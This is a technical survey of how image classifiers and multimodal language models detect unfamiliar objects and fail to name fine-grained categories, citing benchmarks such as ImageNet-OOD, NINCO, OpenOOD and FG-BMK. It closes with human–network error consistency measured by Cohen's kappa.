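A detector might reject a picture because of its style rather than the object it shows. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set to separate these two causes. They selected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes in the full ImageNet collection, so the unknown pictures came from the same source as the known ones. They removed classes that contain or belong to a known class, and pairs that people could hardly tell apart, such as viola and violin. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet's hierarchy is inconsistent about them. This makes the set cleaner than its predecessors, but leaves out look-alike species such as the fur seal.

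The table shows AUROC for four of the nine scores tested, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. ASH-B simplifies the network's features before scoring the image. In the last column, the system should accept sketches of known classes and reject ordinary photographs of unknown ones.

| Score | Known photographs against OpenImage-O | Known photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Known sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
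|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

ASH-B beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but its advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine scores beat the baseline by as much as one point. OpenImage-O comes from a different source, so some of ASH-B's advantage there may have come from detecting that source. The Mahalanobis distance did much worse here than with Bitterwolf and colleagues' best transformer, which was pretrained on a larger collection.

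The last column shows the most damaging result. An AUROC of 39.9% means that in about 60% of pairs, the energy score ranked an unknown object in a photograph as more familiar than a known object in a sketch. Style affects these scores so strongly that they rank most pairs in the wrong order.

Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure each test picture's distance from its nearest ImageNet picture. At the same distance, energy and two other scores flagged drawings and other renditions of known classes as unknown more readily than photographs of new classes. In the second, they applied the scores to untrained networks with random weights. These networks have no known classes, so a sound detector should give an AUROC of about 50% on any pictures. The AUROC was about 50% for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors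 tended to treat blurred pictures as unknown and noisy ones as known. Since these networks had learned nothing about objects, at least part of the response to image quality must come from the network's design and the way the score works.

Zooming in on a picture can lower its familiarity scores even when the network still classifies it correctly. The ResNet-50 correctly classified a picture of an ostrich, and all the scores ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the unknown pictures. After the team zoomed in, the network still gave the correct class a probability of 98%, but the energy score ranked the picture as more familiar than only 83.7% of the unknown pictures. Two scores that use the network's features ranked it as more familiar than only about 61%.

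Some researchers would rather have a detector flag any picture that the classifier gets wrong, whether or not its class is known. In Yang and colleagues' tests, none of the newer scores beat the softmax baseline at this. On ImageNet-OOD, the baseline's AUROC was 86.9%, compared with 84.1% for the highest raw class score. The raw score had been slightly better at separating known from unknown classes, but only because it made misclassified pictures of known classes look more familiar, which makes those errors harder to flag. It did not make unknown objects look less familiar.

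### Better classifiers and better rejection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that are more accurate on their own classes also tend to be better at rejecting objects from unknown ones. On small collections such as digits and CIFAR-10, they trained networks on some of the classes and held back the rest as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones. Across various ImageNet networks, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were similar to the known ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

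Vaze and colleagues also improved rejection by training the classifier better. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small pictures, longer training on more varied pictures, along with other general improvements, raised the softmax baseline's AUROC from 57.7% to 82.7%. Earlier methods designed specifically for rejection had reached at most 79.3%, so much of their apparent advantage over the baseline could have come from better general training.

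One proposed explanation for the link between a classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect unfamiliar objects is calibration. A calibrated classifier is right about, for example, 70% of the pictures to which it assigns 70% confidence. More accurate networks may be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign that something is wrong. But calibration concerns only pictures of known classes, so a well-calibrated classifier could still be confident about an object outside them, such as a wheelchair. Another possible reason is that a network that distinguishes similar birds must learn features such as bill shape, which also differ between known and unknown species.

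To test the effect of similarity, the team made the Semantic Shift Benchmark. For birds, they trained on 100 species and used another 100 as unknowns. They graded each unknown species by its similarity to the known ones, based on how often each of 312 labelled visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, appeared in pictures of each species. For ImageNet, they measured similarity by distance in WordNet. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50, using its highest raw class score to tell known classes from unknown ones.

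| Collection | Less similar unknowns | More similar unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% |

The number of unknown classes mattered much less. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC on ImageNet by only about 0.6 points. A general difference in style is unlikely to explain the bird results, because the known and unknown species come from the same collection. The classifier evidently used some of what distinguishes one species from another, although it ranked about one pair in five wrongly when the species were similar.

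The ImageNet results are less reliable because Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the pictures they checked from the more similar set and 53.4% of those from the less similar one. If these objects looked as familiar as any other known object, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 79% on the first set and 73% on the second. The ResNet-50 scored 78.7% on the second set, above that limit. It probably missed many of the known objects, which would have raised its score. Such labelling errors should lower the scores of better classifiers, so they are unlikely to have created the correlation with accuracy.

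The link between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones depends on the score used. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the softmax baseline's false-positive rate generally fell as accuracy rose. When they used the score that worked best for each network, the relationship disappeared, and the networks trained only on the 1,000 classes all did about equally well. Networks first trained on the larger ImageNet collection mostly did better, even when their accuracy was not outstanding. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) provides weaker evidence against the link. It describes a training method that raised AUROC by one or two points over Vaze and colleagues' method on birds, cars and aircraft without losing accuracy. Accuracy on known classes is therefore a useful guide to rejection, especially with the softmax score, but the two can improve separately.

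### Similar and dissimilar unknowns

Researchers built a shared benchmark, OpenOOD, because methods tested on different datasets were hard to compare. In the first version, described in *OpenOOD* (2022), unknown pictures were "near" if they differed from the training data only in class, and "far" if they also had an obviously different style. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the benchmark to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Its near group consists of NINCO and the more similar ImageNet classes from Vaze and colleagues, and its far group consists of photographs from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

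ImageNet's classes are so varied that it is hard to define what is far from all of them, so Zhang and colleagues sorted collections of unknown objects into near and far groups by how well detectors did on them. Detectors often did much better on the far group, but this is partly a result of the grouping. No method was best on every collection, and all had serious difficulty when the known classes also appeared in unfamiliar styles.

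Using the highest raw class score to detect unfamiliar objects gave an AUROC of 87.9% on OpenImage-O, according to Yang and colleagues, but only 72.8% in Vaze and colleagues' test on ImageNet classes more similar to the known ones. The first figure is an average over 13 networks, and the second is for one ResNet-50. Mislabelled pictures probably lowered the second figure.

Researchers still use these tests. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes ImageNet-O, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its test sets, and *RankOOD* (2026) compares its method with 35 others on near and far unknowns separately. A single average over both groups could hide a complete failure on near unknowns, which resemble the known classes.

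### When the list of names can change

A donut is unknown to an ImageNet classifier because no training label names it. A contrastive image-text model such as CLIP is trained on captioned pictures from the web, which include many donuts, so a donut is unknown to CLIP only in the sense that the user's list of class names omits it. Adding "donut" to the list makes it a known class, but the user can do this only for objects they foresee.

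Without the extra name, CLIP has the same difficulty as other classifiers. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested it using the similarity between each picture and the names of ImageNet's classes. CLIP was good at rejecting the blank and other artificial images but did worse on NINCO than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Four transformers pretrained with CLIP and fine-tuned for ImageNet were also surprisingly poor at rejection, despite their high accuracy. These results are from 2023 and do not cover newer image-text models.

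A multimodal language model can answer "none of these" when the correct name is missing from a list. A fair test of this also needs pictures whose correct name is on the list, because otherwise a model that always answered "none of these" would get a perfect score. The tester should also ask the model to name each object without a list. If it calls an object a donut without a list, but a bagel when "donut" is missing from the list, it has recognised the object and the mistake lies in how it handles the question.

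### The objective, the score and the features

A classifier with suitable features may still label a wheelchair a moped, because it was trained only to tell mopeds, motor scooters and mountain bikes apart. The training pictures contained no wheelchairs, so training never penalised it for calling one a moped.

Some failures come from the choice of score. Liu and colleagues reduced the false-positive rate from 51% to 33% by replacing the softmax score with an energy score, without changing the network. Its outputs already contained the information needed to reject those extra pictures.

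The training objective matters too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the network with a large collection of web pictures as examples of unknown objects. They added a penalty for known pictures with too much energy and unknown ones with too little. The average false-positive rate fell to 3.3%, which shows that the same kind of network can learn to reject such pictures. Fine-tuning also changed the network's features, however, so the result doesn't show that the original ones were good enough. The unknowns were also mostly very different from CIFAR-10's classes. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a related method that also trains on examples of unknowns has not worked on full-sized ImageNet pictures, despite its creators' attempts.

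The fur seals are a better test case because they look so much like sea lions, a known class. The best detector accepted 98% of them as known. But a vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet collection, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% correctly and mistook only 6% for sea lions, so the pictures contain enough information to tell the two apart. The detector's transformer had also trained on the larger collection before its final training on 1,000 classes. Either that final training weakened the features that distinguish fur seals from sea lions, or the distance score failed to use them.

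A linear probe could distinguish these explanations. This would involve freezing the detector's features, training a linear classifier on them to separate fur seals from sea lions, and testing it on new pictures. High accuracy would mean that the score was at fault. Low accuracy would suggest that the features no longer separate the two animals, at least not linearly.

A detector may reject a wheelchair only because the photograph is dark or blurred, so successful rejections need checking as well. A better test would use photographs of a wheelchair and a moped taken in the same street with the same camera, plus a sketch of the moped. A system with a robust concept of a moped would reject the wheelchair and accept both pictures of the moped. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the scores they tested would do worst on the sketch.

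## Multimodal language models: seeing a difference and naming it

A multimodal language model may fail to name a moped even if its vision encoder detects both the pedals and the engine. A connector, usually a small network, converts the encoder's features into the kind of numbers the language model uses to represent words. Developers typically train the system first on captioned pictures, then on questions and answers about pictures. A wrong name can have at least three causes.

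| Source of the error | Example | Sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder's features | Mopeds and motor scooters produce nearly the same features | A linear probe on the features cannot separate the two |
| The link from features to words | The features differ, but the model has not learned which name belongs to which | A probe separates the two, but the model's answers do not |
| Language priors, which are expectations that come from text | The question mentions a scooter, so the model answers "scooter" | The answer changes with the wording while the picture stays the same |

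### Models that score below their own encoders

According to *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues found in 2024 that multimodal language models were far less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet, even when they had to choose from only 100 class names, the most that the older models could handle. The result was surprising because many of these models use CLIP's image encoder.

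*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) compared 15 models of 7 to 13 billion weights, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on pictures from ImageNet and from collections of flowers, pets and food. Each question offered the correct name and the four wrong names that a CLIP-style model had rated most similar to the picture. This kept most of the difficulty of choosing from all the names. CLIP chose the right flower 75.2% of the time from all 102 names and 78.3% of the time from five.

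Molmo, one of the newer models in the comparison, averaged 68.4%. Its encoder, CLIP, scored 86.7% when it matched the pictures with the names on its own. The best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 87.9%, 4.6 points below its own encoder. CLIP's score also depends on its text encoder, which was trained together with its image encoder. But the image features were evidently good enough to support the right choice in many cases where Molmo chose wrongly.

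Skill at other visual tasks poorly predicted how well a model named objects. CogVLM and a version of LLaVA both averaged about 48% on eight tests of general questions about pictures, but CogVLM scored 77.3% on the naming test and the LLaVA model scored 58.1%.

Ghosh and colleagues then built their own models to see what closes the gap. Each row in the table keeps the changes from the rows above it, except the last, which shows Qwen2-VL as its developers trained it. "General questions" is the average score on three other tests.

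| Change | Naming objects | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder, Vicuna language model, no training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Train the connector on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Replace Vicuna with a stronger language model, Qwen2 | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| Replace CLIP with a stronger encoder, DFN-CLIP | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Train the language model on captions too | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.9% | 62.4% |

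The stronger encoder raised the naming score by 5 points and barely changed the score on general questions, so the image features were partly responsible for the naming errors. The stronger language model raised both scores. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this gain to better knowledge of the things named in the options rather than to better formatting, because all the models gave their answers in the requested format.

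The last two rows are the best evidence that the link matters. Both models combine the same encoder with the same basic language model, yet their naming scores differ by 14.5 points. Ghosh and colleagues also took Qwen2-VL before its final training and trained it on the same question-and-answer data as their own models, and it still reached 85.5%. Most of the difference must therefore come from the earlier training or from the way the parts are connected. The team thinks the amount of training is the main reason. It trained its own models on fewer than a million captioned pictures, about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas Qwen2-VL's developers used 1.4 trillion. The team lacked the resources to test this explanation directly.

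### Corrected labels and the form of the answer

Part of the gap between multimodal language models and ordinary classifiers comes from how researchers measure it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* rescored 13 models on the 31,250 validation photographs of 625 ImageNet classes, using the team's new labels. The right-hand column covers the 1,894 photographs whose original label the annotators replaced with a single different one.

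| Model | Original labels | New labels | Photographs with a replaced label |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, multimodal | 64.3% | 72.6% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, multimodal | 68.7% | 76.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o, multimodal | 76.4% | 82.4% | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2, image-text | 84.1% | 87.1% | 33.9% |
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 90.1% | 90.0% | 26.8% |

The new labels narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 from 13.7 points to 7.7. On the photographs whose labels were replaced, the ranking of the models almost reversed, as one would expect if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling errors along with its classes.

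However, the scoring rule exaggerates the gains. The annotators found no valid label for 1,345 photographs, or 4.3% of the total, and the team counted every answer to these as correct. A model that had disagreed with all their original labels would gain 4.3 points without recognising anything. Without these photographs, the published figures imply scores of 81.6% for GPT-4o and 89.6% for EVA-02, a gap of 8 points.

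The new labels are also least certain for the photographs that matter most, those whose original label the annotators had rejected. In a second round, annotators reviewed these photographs with anonymous suggestions that included GPT-4o's answer. They adopted that answer, alone or with another label, in about half of the disputed cases, and GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these photographs rose from 34% to 55%. Some of its apparent mistakes were annotator errors, but the suggestions may also have swayed the annotators.

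When the team gave a model all 1,000 class names and told it to choose one, it sometimes answered with a name that was not on the list. GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of the photographs and LLaVA-OneVision for 26.8%. Earlier studies had counted such answers as wrong. The team instead used a text encoder to turn the answer and every class name into lists of numbers, and chose the class whose list was closest to the answer's. With the new labels, this raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%, but GPT-4o's only from 81.3% to 82.4%.

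This mapping is fairer to a model that uses a synonym, but it can credit a model with a distinction it did not make. If a model answers "bicycle" for a photograph of a mountain bike, and the nearest class name is "mountain bike", the answer counts as correct even though it doesn't specify the kind of bicycle.

Multiple-choice questions can make a model look better still. On a sample of 625 photographs with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when the three wrong options were random classes. It scored 90.7% when they were classes that EVA-02 tended to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% when it had to choose from the full list of classes. A score near 100% may therefore mean only that the wrong options were easy to rule out.

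The 625 classes include few wild animals, so the team also tested the models on 159 photographs of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. GPT-4o scored 84.3% with the expert's labels, and EVA-02 scored 80.5%. GPT-4o identified all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 polecats, while EVA-02 identified 39 of the ferrets and 23 of the polecats. GPT-4o may have favoured the name "ferret" for both animals. The polecat is the ferret's wild ancestor, and the two look so similar that people often tell them apart by their surroundings. EVA-02 may have recognised polecats the same way.

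### From bird to species

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested how finely multimodal models can classify pictures. Their benchmark, FG-BMK, has about a million questions on 280,000 pictures from 13 existing collections. The wrong options are at the same level of the classification as the right one and belong to the same parent group. For a picture of a black-footed albatross, the choice may be between bird and insect, albatross and gull, or black-footed and Laysan albatross.

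InternVL3 answered 99.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly at the level of bird or insect. Its accuracy fell to 90.8% between genera, such as albatrosses and gulls, and to 61.2% between species of one genus. On yes-or-no questions about species it scored 62.5%, where guessing would give 50% if "yes" and "no" are right equally often. Suppose the model knows the answer in a share k of cases and guesses in the rest. Then

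k + (1 - k) / 2 = 0.625

and k is 25%. On this simple assumption, the model could really tell the species apart in only a quarter of the cases.

Yu and colleagues report that accuracy also fell from coarse to fine categories in every other model they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that all of them had difficulty with closely related species. The decline is therefore not limited to small or old models, although its size varies by model.

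The team asked the models about single attributes of birds, such as belly colour or tail shape, to test whether they recognise the details that distinguish species.

| Attribute | InternVL3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the bill | 71.0% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Pattern | 50.1% | 56.1% | 65.0% |
| Colour | 47.4% | 47.2% | 61.2% |
| Size | 52.6% | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| Shape | 31.0% | 48.8% | 47.2% |

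The rows are not equally difficult, because the number of options differs between attributes. Within a row, the newer Gemini model was clearly better than the older one at colour and pattern but no better at shape. Its accuracy on tail shape was 23.5%, below the older version's 32.1%.

These results alone do not show where the problem lies. A model may receive features that describe a tail adequately and still not connect them with the word "notched". Some attributes are also matters of judgement, so an answer that differs from the label may not be a misperception.

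### Comparing features with answers

A more direct way to separate the features from the link is to train a linear probe on a model's features and compare its answers with the model's own. Yu and colleagues did this for several collections, including ordinary photographs of 100 types of aircraft and aerial images of 27 aircraft categories.

| Model | Pictures | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Linear probe |
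|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Ordinary photographs | 58.8% | 77.6% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA | Aerial images | 60.3% | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary photographs | 94.8% | 89.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Aerial images | 70.1% | 65.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | Ordinary photographs | 92.3% | 81.4% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | Aerial images | 71.3% | 62.9% | 96.0% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the features are an important limit on ordinary photographs, and that the link to words is the main limit on aerial images. The second conclusion has much better evidence, because the columns have different chance levels. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only 1% of the time for a probe choosing among 100 types.

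The difference can be large. A model that narrows every aircraft down to two types but cannot choose between them would be right 50% of the time when choosing from all 100 types. If a question instead offers the right type and three others picked at random, the other type the model is considering appears in only 3 of 99 cases, so the model would be right about 98.5% of the time. FG-BMK uses related types as wrong options, so the effect there should be smaller, but the same features could still produce both of Qwen2.5-VL's scores on ordinary photographs.

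On the aerial images, the probe had the harder task and still did far better than the model's answers. The features must therefore contain information about aircraft type that the answers don't reflect. The probe had one advantage, which was training on labelled images from the same collection, so it could learn what each label means there, as well as any regularities of the collection unrelated to aircraft.

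Yu and colleagues think that names for such specialised subjects are rare in the models' training data. As evidence, they report that further training on pictures from these fields greatly improved the answers. Results were similar for pictures of skin conditions, on which LLaVA's probe scored 81.3% and its multiple-choice answers scored 41.8%.

A probe can also underestimate what the features contain. On the collection of 200 bird species, a probe on LLaVA's features reached 79.8% accuracy, while LLaVA itself, after training on labelled examples, named the species correctly 85.6% of the time. It also beat the probe on dogs, cars and food. If the encoder stayed fixed during this training, as is usual for LLaVA, its features contained differences that the rest of the system could use but a linear classifier could not.

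Some information becomes harder to use between the image encoder and the language model. When Yu and colleagues applied the probe to the output of LLaVA's connector instead of the encoder, accuracy on birds fell from 79.8% to 73.2%, and the average loss over five collections was 3.4 points. They suspect this is partly because captions often use only a general term such as "a bird" for a picture of a particular species, so training does not reward the connector for preserving the differences between species. Retraining the connector on captions with exact names recovered part of the loss overall and most of it for dogs.

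LLaVA also learned the names unevenly. On yes-or-no questions about bird species, its accuracy ranged from nearly 90% for some species to about 30% for others, which is worse than guessing, so the model must have been systematically wrong about the latter. After training with equal numbers of pictures per species, it did well on all of them, so none had been too difficult to learn. Yu and colleagues found that the species names hardly occurred in the model's original training on pictures, and they infer that the uneven results came from what the language model had learned from text.

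They also tested the link in the opposite direction, using models that can both interpret and generate pictures. They asked each model to draw, for example, a black-footed albatross, and used a linear probe to check whether the drawing would be classified as that species.

| Model | Real birds | Generated birds | Real aircraft | Generated aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 86.0% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 27.0% |
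| BAGEL | 82.4% | 36.6% | 53.7% | 13.3% |
| BLIP3-o | 85.8% | 65.3% | 79.5% | 36.4% |

The figures for BLIP3-o are uncertain. The values above come from Yu and colleagues' table, but their text reports a fall from 89.9% to 73.7% for birds and from 79.1% to 55.9% for aircraft. Both sets of figures show a fall.

The team takes the result as a sign that a model can separate species without having connected their names to what they look like, but there are other possible explanations. Generated pictures may differ in style from real ones, which would make the probe less accurate whatever the bird looked like. Drawing something is also harder than recognising it, and many people who can pick out an albatross in a photograph could not draw one with the right bill.

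### A familiar animal without its name

The experiments on aerial images compare parts of existing models, whose training data outsiders cannot fully check. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) controlled the training data. They asked what happens if the encoder can recognise zebras and the language model can describe them, but the training that joins the two never pairs a picture of a zebra with the word "zebra".

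1. They chose 15 everyday things, including zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. All are ImageNet classes.
2. For the encoder, they used a transformer trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. CLIP would have been unsuitable, because it has already learned from captions.
3. They confirmed that the language model could answer questions such as "What is a zebra?".
4. They removed every training pair whose text named one of the chosen things, and every pair whose picture probably showed one. This took out at most 9% of the data. In the large experiment, they trained three models, each without five of the things.
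5. They showed the finished models about 100 pictures of each thing and checked whether the description named it.

| System | Trained without the things | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model, 210 million weights | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model that matches pictures with texts | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| LLaVA, 7 billion weights | 21.5% | 87.3% |

The small systems covered only five of the things. In all three, recognition largely disappeared when the pairs were missing, although both halves still had everything they needed. More powerful connectors made almost no difference to the small models.

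In two of its wrong descriptions, LLaVA called a zebra a "black and white striped giraffe" and a pizza a round pie with a crust. The features evidently conveyed the stripes and the crust, and the model described both correctly. A person who had only read about zebras might have combined the stripes with the rest of the animal and concluded that it was a zebra, but the model did not.

Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with some linear algebra. Suppose that the encoder represents a zebra as the sum of a horse and stripes:

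v_zebra = v_horse + v_stripes

A linear connector T that has learned to turn horses and stripes into the right word vectors, w_horse and w_stripes, will then turn a zebra into

T(v_zebra) = w_horse + w_stripes

This is the right result only if the language model also represents the word "zebra" as the sum of those two vectors. The researchers prove that a linear connector can exactly match every concept with its word if and only if every such relation among the picture vectors also holds among the word vectors. Otherwise, the connector can learn the pairs it trains on but can't reliably find the vector for a new word.

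To test whether relations between concepts match in language and vision models, researchers collected pictures for 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Language models ranked the correct fourth concept in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models did so less than 45% of the time. But many of these concepts are cities, countries or abstract words that are hard to show in a picture. The mismatch may be smaller for things that are easy to picture, such as zebras and pizzas, so the comparison supports the general theory better than it explains the particular failures.

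The researchers expect the mismatch to persist in larger models because pictures and texts contain different information, but their results leave this uncertain. The large model did better than the small ones, and they could not tell whether this was due to its size or to pictures the filter had missed. A stricter filter roughly halved its score. In an earlier attempt, the filter had missed about 20 pairs with the spelling "tooth brush", and these were enough for the model to recognise toothbrushes much more often.

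That accident also indicates how easily the gap can be filled. If a commercial model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data will include thousands of captioned images of zebras. The failure is more likely with things that people seldom photograph and label, such as a rare moped or an unusual skin condition. A model may describe the parts of such things correctly and still give the name of something more common.

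### When words override the picture

Even a model with suitable features and the right names can give a wrong answer because the text suggests a different one. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding a false hint to questions about birds, for example that the bird "seems to be a black-footed albatross". For comparison, they blurred the pictures. The table shows the effects of the hint and the strongest blur.

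| Model and question | Original | Blurred picture | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, multiple choice | 74.0% | 64.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, yes or no | 71.5% | 65.6% | 28.7% |
| InternVL3, multiple choice | 61.2% | 55.5% | 51.7% |
| InternVL3, yes or no | 62.5% | 61.9% | 41.5% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that misleading words override the evidence more easily than damage to the picture does. This is clearly true for the yes-or-no questions, where both models did worse than guessing. But in multiple choice, the hint lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy barely more than the blur did. The comparison also depends on how much blur one applies, since there is no common scale for the strength of a sentence and a blur.

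A model that cannot tell two albatrosses apart can reasonably follow a user's hint, which may be the best evidence it has. But the team found that false hints also strongly affected yes-or-no answers about coarse categories, which the models got almost entirely right from the picture alone.

The other photographs in a request can have a similar influence. The relabelling team sent GPT-4o photographs in groups of ten. Its accuracy against the original labels was 86.0% when all ten came from the same class and 75.8% when the classes were mixed, because it tended to give the whole group one label. The team therefore used mixed groups for its main results. Grouping the photographs by class would have led to an overestimate of how well the model recognises each one.

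A prior can also come from general knowledge, with no hint in the question. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), tested models with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs. According to Gideoni and colleagues, models often relied on what they had learned from text, that chickens have two legs, and miscounted the legs in the picture. A test with unaltered pictures would not reveal this habit, because it gives the right answer for an ordinary chicken.

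Gideoni and colleagues tested whether such errors are related to how far a model's encoder and language model agree about which things are similar. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the encoder. Versions with better agreement tended to do better on the altered pictures and on three other tests known for simple failures, but agreement was hardly related to performance on two tests of reasoning. This fits the idea that poor agreement causes some of the errors, but it is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that improving agreement would remove them. They describe the failures as persisting in very capable models. However, their own versions of LLaVA are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how often the newest commercial models make these mistakes.

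A wrong count does not prove that the error comes from a language prior, since the encoder may have missed the third leg. One could check by cropping the picture to only the legs. If the model then counts three, the features were adequate and the prior about chickens probably caused the error. If it still counts two, the features or the link are more likely at fault.

The same check would work for a mountain bike with an engine in place of its pedals. If a model calls the whole vehicle a bicycle and says that it has pedals, an experimenter can show it only the middle of the frame and ask what is there. If it answers "an engine", the model can recognise the defining part, but it names and describes the whole vehicle based on the familiar look of the rest. Asking the same question about an unaltered bicycle would show whether the model reports engines where there are none.

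## Comparing networks with people, and looking inside them

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures. A network that has learned the distinctions people use should tend to fail on the same pictures as people, and its features should be similar for objects that people find similar. Researchers have tested both predictions and have also looked for the patterns that a network's features respond to.

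### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows whether two observers, human or artificial, get the same pictures wrong more often than they would by chance. It uses Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Suppose a network gets 90% of the pictures right and a person gets 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 82%, then

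kappa = (0.82 - 0.74) / (1 - 0.74) = 0.31

On 100 pictures, this means they share six errors instead of two. A kappa of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the observers fail on exactly the same pictures.

Kappa ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If a person calls a moped a motor scooter and a network calls it a teapot, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Kappa also depends on accuracy. The network in the example makes only ten errors per 100 pictures, so it can share at most ten with the person, and kappa cannot exceed 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is zero whenever one observer makes no errors and the other makes some. They also show how to interpret kappa when two observers are equally accurate. For example, a kappa of 0.31 is what one would expect if one observer copied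 the other's successes and failures on 31% of the pictures and responded independently on the rest.

### Networks agree with one another

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with ten people on the cue-conflict images, which combine one object's shape with another's texture. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had a kappa of 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The highest kappa in the study, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs.

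Differences in accuracy explain part of the gap between networks and people, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also concludes. In a test with silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%. Two observers with those accuracies cannot have a kappa above 0.56.

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) suggest that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. If so, two different designs trained on ImageNet should agree more than two copies of one design trained on different pictures. The table shows the kappa between an ordinary ResNet-50 and four other networks.

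| Compared with | Sketches | Stylised pictures | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The results mostly fit the prediction, although the difference on silhouettes is small. The value of 0.09 also overstates the effect of the training pictures, because the network trained on stylised pictures is much more accurate on them than the ordinary network is. BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches, was also trained on ImageNet, but it mostly agreed less with ResNet-50 than the transformer did. Evidently, a network also needs enough flexibility to learn the shared shortcuts.

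### Image-text models and blurred pictures

The 2021 study tested 52 models on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, noisy images and rotated ones. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, in a procedure much like that of the cue-conflict experiment. Wolff, Klein and colleagues later used the same benchmark in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026).

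| Observer | Average kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 56% |
| EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra images | 0.17 | 83% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 71% |
| Large OpenCLIP model | 0.28 | 78% |
| Large OpenCLIP model, given blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |

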